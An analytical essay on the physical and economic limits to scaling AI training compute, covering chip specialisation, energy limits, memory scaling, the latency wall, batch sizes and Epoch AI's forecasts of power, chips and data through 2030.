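Bitcoin mining is the clearest example of the gains from chip specialisation and their limits. The best mining chips became about 600,000 times as fast per square millimetre as an ordinary processor, but after the first switch to dedicated chips, nearly all the improvement came from better transistors. Mining computes a single fixed formula, so designers had few new ways to arrange the computation.

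There is also a theoretical argument that specialisation has limits. Some steps in a calculation need the results of others, so even a chip with unlimited parallel circuits has to work through the longest chain of dependent steps. A designer can shorten the chain by merging several steps into one circuit or, at the extreme, by replacing them with a table of every possible answer. Such a table has 65,536 entries for two 8-bit numbers and more than four billion for two 16-bit numbers. Each way of specialising a chip therefore reaches a point where the next gain requires too many transistors. When transistors stop getting cheaper, the chip reaches what Fuchs and Wentzlaff named the accelerator wall.

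In a post for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, Fuchs and Wentzlaff described a paradox of specialisation. The stable, highly parallel calculations best suited to a specialised chip are also the ones whose designs settle soonest. They concluded that specialisation was not a long-term remedy for the end of Moore's law.

Their projection for neural networks was too pessimistic, at least as a guide to AI chips in general. It assumed that the 5-nanometre generation of transistors would be the last, but Rubin uses a 3-nanometre one. It also relied on four years of data about image recognition on FPGAs, which they warned was harder to predict than older uses. In the SIGARCH post, they noted that returns in deep learning were still rising. Nvidia's chips gained about 75-fold in FLOP/s per transistor between 2016 and 2026, including the gain from using shorter numbers. But the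 pattern they described has begun to show in 16-bit arithmetic, where most of the gain came with the first few generations of matrix units. Developers can avoid the wall as long as they find new calculations to specialise in, such as 4-bit training, but each can deliver its gain only once.

### Better transistors against better designs

*Defying Moore* approached the question from the other side by asking how much smaller transistors help AI if the design stays the same. It divided the work into three parts. Some operations have to wait for arithmetic, some for data from memory, and some for delays within the chip. The overall speedup is

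speedup = 1 / (memory share / memory speedup + arithmetic share / arithmetic speedup + delay share / delay speedup)

Going from 12-nanometre to 3-nanometre transistors fits 6.7 times as many arithmetic circuits into the same area and lets them run about 2.2 times as fast, a 14.5-fold gain in arithmetic throughput. The study assumed that memory does not get faster, since designers can attach faster memory to either kind of chip. It estimated that a language model spends 64% of its running time on arithmetic, 10% on delays and 26% on memory. Speeding up arithmetic 14.5 times and delays 2.6 times cuts the running time to about 0.34 of the original (0.044 for arithmetic, 0.039 for delays and 0.26 for memory), so the whole model runs only 2.9 times as fast. Moore's law would suggest an eightfold gain over three generations. From 7 to 3 nanometres, the gain is at most 1.45-fold.

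The formula was fairly accurate when tested on two Nvidia chips. For the language model BERT, the predicted speedup was 2.3-fold and the measured one was 2.1-fold. The 2.9-fold figure assumes that memory speed stays the same, but chip designers improve memory too. If memory also became four times as fast, the formula would give a 6.8-fold speedup. Memory speed has its own limits, but the result mainly shows that denser transistors help much less without faster memory.

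The study then simulated a specialised chip called Galileo, built with old 12-nanometre transistors. Galileo drops the large stores of temporary data that a GPU needs for running thousands of small tasks at once. Small helper processors send data to the arithmetic circuits before the circuits need it, so they spend less time idle. One version had about the same peak speed as Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 on a much smaller chip. On a standard set of AI tests, it trained models 2.2 times as fast as the A100, with six times the energy efficiency. A larger version trained models only 10% faster than the 5-nanometre H100.

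This is good evidence that chip design can still improve, but it has serious limits. Nobody built Galileo, and the study simulated single chips, not the large clusters that frontier training needs. The larger version was also slower than the H100 at training BERT, the test closest to a modern language model, because the H100 used 8-bit numbers. Galileo could use 8-bit numbers too, but its main advantage is keeping its multipliers busy, and the gain from that is limited. If a training run achieves 35% of peak speed, perfect use of the same circuits would make it less than three times as fast.

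### A threshold for narrow hardware

The most recent argument for a limit concerns how to divide a chip between narrow and programmable circuits. Amdahl's law, from 1967, gives the speedup of a program when only part of it can use more processors. If a tenth of the work has to run one step at a time, even unlimited processors make the program only ten times as fast. Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, replaced the number of processors with a fixed hardware budget:

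time = (1 − S) / (1 + (R − 1)x) + S / (1 − x)

Here x is the share of the budget that goes to narrow circuits, and R is how many times more efficient they are than programmable circuits at the work they suit. S is the share of the work that stays on programmable circuits, because extra compute keeps improving its results and researchers keep changing its methods. The time is 1 when there are no narrow circuits.

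If narrow circuits are ten times as efficient as general ones and half the work suits them, giving them the best share of the chip, a sixth, cuts the time by 20%. If only a tenth of the work suits them, the best share is zero, because any space they take adds at least as much time to the other nine tenths as they save. Narrow circuits save time only if S, the share of work that doesn't suit them, is less than 1 − 1/R, where R is how many times as efficient they are. They save little if S is only slightly below this threshold. For example, when S is 90%, even a twentyfold advantage saves less than 1% of the time.

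Lu's model is conceptual and contains no measurements. It also assumes that narrow circuits cannot speed up the changing part of the work. This assumption is less limiting than it sounds, because Lu counts matrix units as programmable when software can use them for many kinds of model. On this view, the TPU succeeded because Google built it for matrix multiplication in general rather than for one particular network. The threshold therefore doesn't imply that matrix accelerators have stopped improving. It does count against building training chips around a single version of the Transformer, since developers keep changing the details. That objection is weaker for a company that runs the same model billions of times, because nearly all of its work is fixed.

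### The case for another thousandfold

In *AI+HW 2035*, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) propose making AI training and use a thousand times more efficient within ten years. The group, which includes researchers from Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and several universities, has high confidence in a hundredfold gain within five years and moderate confidence in the full thousandfold gain in six to ten. The thousandfold figure is the product of three gains: 10-fold from better algorithms and models, 20-fold from better silicon and better use of it, and 5-fold from whole systems, such as power supply and networks.

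The main hardware proposal for reducing the energy used to move data is to stack memory directly on top of processors or to calculate inside the memory. Chen and colleagues also report that real AI systems often run at 5% to 20% of their capacity, and want to raise this to at least 60%. That change alone would multiply useful compute by 3 to 12, though the gain would be smaller for large training runs, which already use more of their capacity.

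The proposal is a research agenda and does not derive its three factors in detail. One factor is algorithmic progress, so anyone who has already allowed for better algorithms would be counting it twice. Excluding it leaves a hundredfold gain from hardware and systems. That seems possible, given that Nvidia's chips gained more than that per joule in the past decade, but much of the past gain came from using number formats with fewer bits. If developers used the whole hundredfold gain to get more compute from the same power, it would cover less than three years of fivefold annual growth.

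### Chips that depart from the GPU

Developers have trained the largest known models on programmable digital accelerators with separate memory, mostly GPUs and TPUs. Several other designs could be much more efficient, but usually only at running trained models.

Groq 3, which Nvidia sells alongside Rubin, works from memory on the chip. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years*, it can read that memory at 150 terabytes a second, nearly eight times Rubin's speed. That speed helps in running a model, because the chip has to read all the weights in use for every token it produces. But each chip holds only 500 megabytes, so a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters would need 2,000 of them, compared with four Rubin chips. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, which would raise the number of Groq 3 chips to 32,000. Groq 3 also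 delivers only about a quarter as much 8-bit arithmetic per transistor as Rubin, and Nvidia offers it for running models, not for training them.

Cerebras's wafer-sized devices have much more memory on the silicon. In 2023, the company used them to train a language model with 13 billion parameters, keeping the weights in separate memory and streaming them onto the wafer. By the six-FLOP rule, that run took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra.

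A more extreme option is to build a model's weights into the wiring. The chip then doesn't have to fetch them from memory, and a multiplier with one fixed input can be very small. The startup Taalas has made such a chip for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. It can run that model very fast, but it cannot train a new one, because its weights are fixed.

Analogue chips use the physics of electric circuits to do arithmetic. Each weight is stored as the conductance of a component (how easily current flows through it), and each input is a voltage. The current through a component equals the voltage times the conductance, and currents that flow into the same wire add up, so a grid of components can multiply a whole matrix in one step. However, the components are noisy and their conductances drift, which Chen and colleagues describe as largely unsolved problems for large grids of many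 new memory types. Noise and drift are a problem for training, which needs many small, accurate changes to the weights. In 2023, IBM researchers ran a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights on analogue chips, but no analogue chip is known to have trained a large language model.

Optical chips multiply by changing the brightness or phase of light as it passes through. Light carries data between chips very well, but converting electrical signals into light and back takes energy. Chen and colleagues expect optical accelerators to become useful for some AI work in six to ten years. The company Lightmatter reported in 2025 that its optical processor had run a version of BERT, a much smaller task than training a frontier model.

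Thermodynamic chips use the random electrical noise that designers of other chips try to suppress. Their circuits settle into different states with probabilities that the user can adjust, which could help with models that generate pictures or text by random sampling. The startup Extropic estimated in 2025 that such a chip could use about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU on a simple image test. The estimate came largely from simulation, and no thermodynamic chip has trained or run a large language model.

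The large efficiency figures for these chips are therefore of little use for judging training compute so far. The chips could still help training indirectly, because developers would have more GPUs left for it if cheaper chips took over running models. Reasoning training would benefit more directly, because much of its compute is used to have a model generate attempts at problems.

### What narrow chips cost new ideas

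In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Researchers had most of the methods needed for deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but for decades ordinary processors were too slow at matrix multiplication to train them. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs, chips originally designed for video games.

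Hooker worries that specialised AI chips now put other ideas at the same disadvantage. Her example is capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to help computers recognise objects from different angles. It uses unusual operations that run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. A new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, so nobody would build one for an unproven idea.

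According to Nvidia's figures, a calculation that needed ordinary 32-bit arithmetic ran at half the chip's top speed on the P100, but runs at about 1/270 of the top training speed on Rubin. A new kind of model that cannot use matrix units would have to be hundreds of times more efficient than a Transformer just to make up for the slower arithmetic.

Developers have so far suffered few known losses. The Transformer suits GPUs because it can process all the words of a training text at once, and models built on it have kept improving. Researchers can also often rewrite a new method as matrix multiplication. But the objection affects how to count the gains from specialisation, because the 1,650-fold improvement since 2016 applies to models that learn through matrix multiplication on numbers with very few bits. If transformative AI needs a different kind of calculation, the relevant improvement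 could be as low as the 12-fold gain in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, at least until someone builds a chip for it.

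## The physical limits on ordinary chips

Every chip, however specialised, gives off heat with each operation, needs memory to store data and, in a large training run, has to exchange data with other chips. Energy, memory and communication each limit training compute, but developers can get around some of these limits by buying more chips.

### The least energy a calculation can use

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. A bit that could be either 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. The lost disorder has to reappear somewhere else, and it does so as heat. The minimum is

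energy per erased bit = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this comes to about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

According to Nvidia, a 100-megawatt data centre can run 40,000 Rubin chips with a combined peak of 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s for training with 4-bit numbers. That is 7 × 10^-14 joules per operation, about 25 million times Landauer's limit.

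This ratio greatly overstates how much chips can improve, because a FLOP requires far more than erasing one bit. Even a bare 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch during an operation. Each switch also needs far more than the minimum energy to be reliable. The chance that random heat flips a bit is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy holding the bit in place. At Landauer's limit, that chance is one half. A chip with 80 billion transistors and 1.8 billion clock cycles a second has about 1.5 × 10^20 opportunities for an error every second, so keeping errors to one a second takes about 67 times Landauer's limit per bit. Allowing for 30 switches, each at 67 times the limit, reduces the ratio from 25 million to about 12,000, before counting any energy for wires.

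Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far conventional chips could go. (CMOS is the standard way of building digital circuits from silicon transistors.) They divided the energy of an operation into two parts:

energy per FLOP = switches × energy per switch + wires × length × capacitance per metre × voltage²

Capacitance measures how much charge a wire needs to reach a given voltage. Ho and colleagues assumed that each switching transistor charges one wire. They chose a range of values for every quantity in a chip designed to be as energy-efficient as possible.

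| Quantity | Range at the limit | H100 or similar chips |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | 10^-16 J or more |
| Switches per 4-bit FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nm | about 240 nm |
| Capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 F | 2 × 10^-10 F |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | about 0.7 V |

They then drew random values from these ranges many times, which gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit FLOP per joule. Since a multiplier's circuitry grows with the square of the number of digits, they divided by 16 to get a 16-bit figure, which is about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the remaining gain could easily be as low as 40-fold or as high as 1,000-fold.

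In existing chips, wires probably use more energy than transistors. At the physical limit, the two would use about the same amount, taking the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale. The capacitance of wires per metre barely changed between 2007 and 2022. The number of switches is uncertain because it depends on how specialised the chip is. The H100 has at least 49,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. A bare multiplier would need about 4,800, but a chip without any of the other transistors could only multiply.

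The estimate is optimistic because it counts only the short wires within the arithmetic circuits. By Ho and colleagues' figures, fetching a 16-bit number from DRAM takes about 80 picojoules. That is enough energy for more than 500 16-bit operations today, and for about 23,000 at the estimated limit. Unless fetching also took much less energy, a real chip could approach the limit only if it used each fetched number tens of thousands of times.

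The estimated limit would allow computing 180 times as energy-efficient as a whole data centre of Rubin chips at 16 bits, and 340 times at 4 bits. If Rubin chips could work at peak speed throughout, a run of 10^32 FLOP in a hundred days would draw 830 gigawatts, compared with 2.5 gigawatts at the limit. Even at the limit, a run of 10^35 FLOP in the same time would draw 2,500 gigawatts, roughly two thirds of the average output of all the world's power stations.

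### Cannell and Veedrac on energy

In 2021 Jacob Cannell and Veedrac debated whether energy was already the main limit on chips. Cannell gave a 65% chance that standard accelerators would perform ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of a hundred times as many. Cannell expected a factor of about 2 in the tenfold gain to come from better transistors and 5 from better matrix units for low-precision numbers. Veedrac was more pessimistic because even transistor density was not on course to rise tenfold by 2028, and the energy per switch improves more slowly than density.

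Cannell thought energy was the constraint GPU designers cared about most. If transistor density doubles and efficiency doesn't, a chip at its power limit has to leave more of its transistors idle, so the extra transistors would add little speed. Engineers call the idle transistors dark silicon.

Veedrac replied that Nvidia was running its chips at such high power that the last part of it added very little performance. With more transistors, a designer could run all of them more slowly and at a lower voltage, and get more work from the same power. Laptops already run the same silicon as desktop graphics cards this way. Veedrac also treated the cost of supplying power and the difficulty of removing heat as separate problems, and thought neither was close to a physical limit.

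Veedrac's view of power has held up well. Cannell cited the 250 watts of Nvidia's A100 as evidence of a tight limit, but Nvidia's Rubin draws around 2,000. Electricity was also still cheap compared with hardware in 2023, when Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 and five years of its electricity about $3,000. But Cannell was right that efficiency would matter, because Nvidia would not have had to raise the power of its chips so much if Rubin needed less energy per operation.

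The efficiency forecast is harder to grade. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* includes an estimate by Anthropic's model Claude that operations per joule had risen about 2.9-fold at fixed precision, which would become roughly 8-fold by 2028 if the trend continued. Veedrac noted that the move to shorter numbers made any grade debatable. The faster version of the A100 performed 3.12 × 10^14 sixteen-bit FLOP/s at 400 watts. Rubin performs two to three times as many operations per joule at 16 bits, and about 20 to 25 times as many in its 4-bit format as the A100 did at 16 bits. Cannell had explicitly included low-precision matrix units, so by that standard the tenfold gain has arrived two years early.

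### What reversible computing would change

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can in principle avoid erasing any. An ordinary AND gate turns two input bits into one output bit, and when the output is 0, the inputs can't be recovered from it. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run backwards. After copying out the final answer, it can undo its intermediate steps and recover most of the energy it used to charge its wires.

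To recover that energy, the circuit has to change its voltages gradually. An ordinary chip connects a wire to the full voltage at once and turns the energy into heat. When the voltage rises slowly, doubling the time it takes roughly halves the loss. A reversible chip that ran at a tenth of the speed might therefore use a tenth of the energy per operation, but developers would need ten times as many circuits to get the same compute, plus more to store and undo the intermediate steps. Buying more silicon to save electricity only makes sense if silicon is cheap. Slower circuits would also lengthen any part of training that has to happen in sequence.

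Ho and colleagues left reversible chips out of their estimate and described them as very hard to build with standard digital circuits. They also left out analogue chips, optical signals and calculation inside memory. Their limit therefore applies to chips as they are built now, and a reversible computer that uses ordinary bits rather than qubits could exceed it.

### Memory cells that have almost stopped shrinking

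The fast memory on a processor is SRAM. Each SRAM cell has six transistors, four of which form a loop that keeps restoring the stored bit. The transistors have to be closely matched, or the cell may lose its bit when the chip reads it. Random differences between transistors grow as the transistors get smaller.

SRAM has consequently improved much less than arithmetic circuits. According to Lammers, a contributor to Semiconductor Digest, TSMC's 2-nanometre process stores 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, compared with 32 in its 5-nanometre process, which went into Apple's M1 in 2020. That is a gain of 19% in about five years. The memory cells themselves didn't shrink. TSMC gives the area of a cell at 2 nanometres as 0.021 square micrometres, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A* gives the same area for the 5-nanometre process. The gain must have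 come from fitting the supporting circuits more tightly around the cells. Even if those circuits took no space, density would rise by only another quarter.

Intel has reached the same density with a cell of the same size, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025), so the problem isn't limited to TSMC. Each new process also becomes less valuable, because SRAM takes up a growing share of the chip as the rest shrinks. In an example from WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022*, a chip moved to a 3-nanometre process would shrink to 44 mm², and nearly 30% of that would be SRAM that hadn't shrunk. Designs that keep the whole model on the chip are affected most. At 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, a trillion 8-bit weights would fill three wafers.

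DRAM is denser because each cell needs only one transistor and a capacitor, which stores the bit as electric charge. The charge has to be large enough for a circuit at the end of a long wire to detect. The amount of charge a capacitor can hold depends on its surface area, so when manufacturers make it narrower they also have to make it taller. Very tall, thin capacitors are hard to make, and *The pace of progress, 4 years later* puts DRAM density growth at only about twofold a decade.

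AI developers have avoided some of this problem with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a stack of DRAM chips placed next to the processor. Many short connections let the processor read from the stack quickly. Nvidia's data-centre figures imply that each Rubin chip has about 300 gigabytes of HBM and reads it at 20 terabytes a second. The P100 of 2016 had 16 gigabytes and read them at 0.72 terabytes a second. Capacity rose about 19-fold and reading speed 28-fold in ten years, but the speed of the fastest arithmetic for training rose 1,650-fold. To run at peak speed, a Rubin chip has to do about sixty times as much arithmetic for each byte it reads as the P100 did.

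Stacking finished chips adds capacity without making each bit much cheaper. With 3D DRAM, manufacturers would instead build many layers of cells into a single chip, as they already do with flash memory. They could then increase density by adding layers even if the cells stopped shrinking. They would have to redesign the cell, but the plan has become credible enough that Veedrac now thinks DRAM is more likely to survive than it seemed in 2021.

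DRAM placed directly on top of a processor could replace some of its SRAM. SemiAnalysis describes a demonstration by TSMC that achieved 63.7 megabits per square millimetre, less than twice the density of good SRAM. Micron's newest DRAM was about nine times denser than TSMC's memory, but too slow for the same job. The area under TSMC's memory held only the circuits that controlled it, so a useful product is some way off.

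Progress in ordinary transistors has also slowed. TSMC's next process, A16, was due to enter mass production in late 2026 with 8% to 10% more density than its predecessor and 15% to 20% lower power, according to the VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026). The industry roadmap's target for finer wires is now five years later than before, and its 2022 edition projected that the distance between transistor gates would fall only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. If the other dimension shrank by the same proportion, density would rise just 1.6-fold. Better packaging can make up for some of this, but the roadmap no longer supports a plan that relies on smaller transistors.

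Developers can still increase the total memory in a training cluster despite these limits, because each additional chip brings its own SRAM and HBM. But they will need more chips and will have to make them work together.

### Why extra chips eventually stop helping

Training proceeds in steps, and each step updates every weight after the model processes a batch of text. Chips can share the work of a step by taking different pieces of text, different layers or different parts of a matrix, but they cannot start a step until the previous one has updated the weights.

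Suppose eight chips share a matrix multiplication, and each takes half of every dimension. Each chip does an eighth of the arithmetic but handles blocks of numbers a quarter of the original size, so each operation requires twice as much data movement. With further splitting, the chips eventually spend more time moving data than calculating. An H100 can do about 300 eight-bit multiplications and additions in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its memory, so it starts to wait for data when the matrices are smaller than about 900 by 900. Data from other chips arrives more slowly than data from its own memory.

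Adding chips beyond this point still speeds up training, but each one adds less. If the share of peak speed that a cluster achieves falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of chips, eight times as many chips make training four times as fast.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, used a simulation to find when this would happen. They assumed a three-month run on H100s, with fast links within groups of eight chips and slower ones between groups. For each size of run, the program searched for the best way to divide the work. With ordinary models, efficiency fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain once runs exceeded about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. For models that use only part of their parameters for each word, the threshold was 7 × 10^28. For ordinary models on the older A100, it was 3 × 10^28, slightly higher than on the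 H100, because Nvidia had sped up the H100's arithmetic more than its memory and links.

Latency, or delay, sets a stricter limit. Even a tiny message takes time to reach another chip, and even a multiplication of small matrices takes time to start and finish. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100, and allowed 9 microseconds to include network delay.

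Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains how these microseconds limit a whole run. A standard rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with N parameters then needs 20N/B steps, where B is the number of tokens in a batch. Each layer involves two matrix multiplications on the way forward and two rounds on the way back, so a step takes at least four delays per layer:

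shortest possible training time = (20N / B) × 4 × layers × delay

With batches of 4 million tokens and 100 layers, each step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Three months allow about 2.2 billion such steps, enough to train a model with 440 trillion parameters. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that training would take about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Because of this limit, called the latency wall, a larger run of this kind couldn't finish in three months with any number of chips.

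Veedrac's moon-sized computer avoids this problem only by making few updates, about two thousand times fewer than the run at the latency wall.

### How the wall could move

The number of parameters and the amount of training text both grow with model size, so the compute at the wall depends on the square of the other quantities. Doubling the batch size or the run length, or halving the delay or the number of layers, raises it fourfold. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* describes runs of more than a year as unlikely under current conditions. A one-year run would raise the wall sixteenfold, to about 3 × 10^32 FLOP.

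Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated better hardware. They thought a tenfold reduction in delay was about the most present technology could achieve, because the remaining delay would be only a few times as long as a single DRAM read.

| Change to the H100 cluster | Efficiency starts to fall at |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| A tenth of the delay | 10^29 FLOP |
| Fast links between all chips | 4 × 10^29 FLOP |
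| A tenth of the delay and fast links between all chips | 5 × 10^31 FLOP |
| A tenth of the delay and unlimited network speed | 9 × 10^31 FLOP |

Either improvement alone gives at most a factor of 20, but both together give a factor of more than 2,000. Manufacturers have made progress mainly on links. Nvidia now joins 72 Rubin chips in a rack, compared with the eight H100s in the simulation. This should postpone the slowdown, but part of the benefit is lost because Rubin's 8-bit arithmetic is nearly nine times as fast as the H100's, while its memory is only about six times as fast. According to Epoch AI, delay has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure since 2017.

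Larger batches look more promising. The purpose of a batch is to estimate which change in the weights will reduce the model's errors, and averaging over more text makes the estimate less noisy. Once it is accurate enough, extra text adds little. A simple model of this is

progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

When the batch size equals the noise scale, known as the critical batch size, a training step makes half the maximum progress. A step with a batch ten times larger makes 91% of the maximum, so using ten times as much text per step yields only 1.8 times as much progress.

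The critical batch size rises as models improve, because a better model's errors are subtler and take more examples to reveal. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed it grows as the sixth root of training compute. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek had found roughly a cube root, which would postpone the slowdown from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, but many of their models had trained on unusually large amounts of text. Epoch AI also tried assuming that the critical batch size grows with the number of training tokens to the power 0.47, which put the slowdown at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

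Later research supports fairly fast growth in the critical batch size. *Power Lines* (2025) found that it follows a power law in the amount of training text, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) describes similar findings. *Power Lines* also cites an earlier formula, fitted to a model with 302 million parameters. Under that formula, a run on 15.6 trillion tokens, as many as Llama 3.1 used, could use batches of about 36 million tokens. Batches that size, nine times the assumed 4 million, would raise the latency wall about eightyfold. This is a long extrapolation from a small model, but it suggests that assuming a fixed batch of 4 million is too pessimistic for very large runs.

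Developers can also change the batch size during training. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that the critical batch size starts near zero and rises quickly at first. They started training a billion-parameter model on small batches and enlarged the batches as it learned. The model took 43% fewer steps than the original version and was slightly better. The same reduction in steps in a very large run would raise the latency wall about threefold.

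The method for calculating updates, called the optimiser, also matters. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that a newer optimiser, Muon, needed less text than the standard AdamW to reach the same quality, and that this advantage did not shrink with very large batches. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) found that Muon's critical batch size was at least comparable to AdamW's and sometimes larger. Batches still had a limit. In one of that paper's tests, the largest batch took ten times as much computation as the critical one to reach the same result.

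Researchers know less about using fewer layers. Developers usually make larger models deeper, but few studies have measured how much ability a wide, shallow model would lose. Epoch AI cites experiments that removed up to half of the middle layers from a trained model with little loss of ability. If developers could leave those layers out from the start, the wall would rise nearly fourfold. The wall also depends on synchronising all chips at every update. Letting groups of chips train separately for a while would reduce waiting but might produce a worse model.

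In an earlier estimate, from August 2024, Epoch AI put the wall between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP. It assumed batches that started from 60 million tokens and runs of up to nine months, which raise the wall, but also much longer delays per layer and deeper models, which lower it. The two estimates therefore agree partly by luck, and 2 × 10^31 could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

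### Which limits more chips can offset

Memory already limits chips, because SRAM cells have stopped shrinking and HBM has improved far more slowly than arithmetic speed. If the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year from GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, it will reach the slowdown at 2 × 10^28 FLOP in about two years and the latency wall in just over six. The energy limit of conventional transistors is probably further away. GPUs have doubled their efficiency about every 2.7 years, and at that rate they would not reach 200 times the H100's efficiency until the early 2040s. Shortages of power and chips are likely to matter before the latency wall does, since they were the tightest limits in Epoch AI's comparison of the obstacles to scaling through 2030, and latency was the most distant. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that renting H100s for a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost more than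 a trillion dollars in 2024.

More chips can make up for slow progress in memory, for slow links (at a rising cost per useful FLOP) and, if there is enough electricity, for inefficient energy use. They cannot shorten a sequence of steps that each have to wait for the last, so the latency wall is the only one of these limits that more spending alone cannot overcome. That wall is well above the 2 × 10^30 FLOP that Davidson's 20% automation would need with 2030 methods at the slower rate of algorithmic progress. But it is below the 2 × 10^32 FLOP that automating nearly all cognitive tasks would need even at the faster rate. Reaching the second target would probably require longer runs, larger batches, shallower models or quicker links, all of which are possible on ordinary chips.

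## Whether money, power and factories can supply larger training runs

The latency wall would allow training runs about 20,000 times as large as GPT-6 Astra's, but a developer would also need enough electricity, chips, training data and funding to carry one out.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each of these supplies would allow by 2030. It took forecasts from utilities, chip companies and analysts, gave each uncertain quantity a range, and repeatedly drew values from those ranges in a simulation. It assumed that a run would last two to nine months and that one developer could use 10% to 40% of the available power or chips.

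| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | Chips equal to 20–400 million H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

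Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, which is also the size that fourfold annual growth from 2024 models would reach. It expected power to be the tightest limit, followed by chip manufacturing.

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. With its share of cooling and networking, each H100 needs about 1,700 watts, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Power would then need to rise only about 200-fold, to 6 gigawatts.

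To see whether one company could get that much, Epoch AI projected that US data centres would grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts, with 60 gigawatts going to uses other than AI. If the largest AI company had a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and used 80% of its share for one run, that run would have 8 gigawatts. No single site was likely to supply that, but a company can split each batch of text between distant sites, which exchange results only once per batch. On an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, each exchange takes at least 110 milliseconds. This allows up to 240 million updates in 300 days, enough for a run of 6 × 10^31 FLOP with batches of 60 million tokens.

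The data ceiling follows from the usual rules of six FLOP per parameter per token and 20 tokens per parameter, which together give

training compute = 0.3 × tokens²

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a training run of roughly 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Images and video might triple the supply of data, allowing runs about ten times as large. The range of estimates is very wide, mainly because nobody knows how many text tokens to count for each image or second of video. Epoch AI considered values from 2 to 290.

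Developers can also have models write training text. Suppose a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, writes the text for a successor that takes ten times as much compute to train. Writing a token normally takes 2N FLOP. Having the model reason step by step, so that its text is good enough to learn from, raises this about tenfold, to 20N. The successor has √10 times as many parameters and needs √10 times as many tokens. Writing its text therefore takes about 63ND FLOP, and training it takes 60ND. By this estimate, using synthetic text would about double the compute needed for a given model, but developers would never run out of text. Epoch considered this too speculative to include in its ceilings.

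In 2025 Google DeepMind commissioned a new forecast, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which relies more on extrapolating trends. Epoch put the largest training runs of 2030 at about 10^29 FLOP, half the earlier figure, but expected them to need 10 gigawatts instead of 6. One likely reason is that Epoch no longer expected runs to get much longer. It was also more confident about synthetic data, because reasoning training had shown that a little human-written material can yield a lot of it. DeepSeek's R1 model generated trillions of tokens from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems. The largest remaining uncertainty was whether anyone would invest some $200 billion in the necessary machines. *AI in 2030* describes 10^29 FLOP as a thousand times the compute of the leading models of the time, but it is only 200 times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4.

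### How training runs can outgrow the supply of chips

The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. The 2.5-fold rate is about what one would expect, given that the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year and each dollar buys 49% more computing power than a year earlier (1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5).

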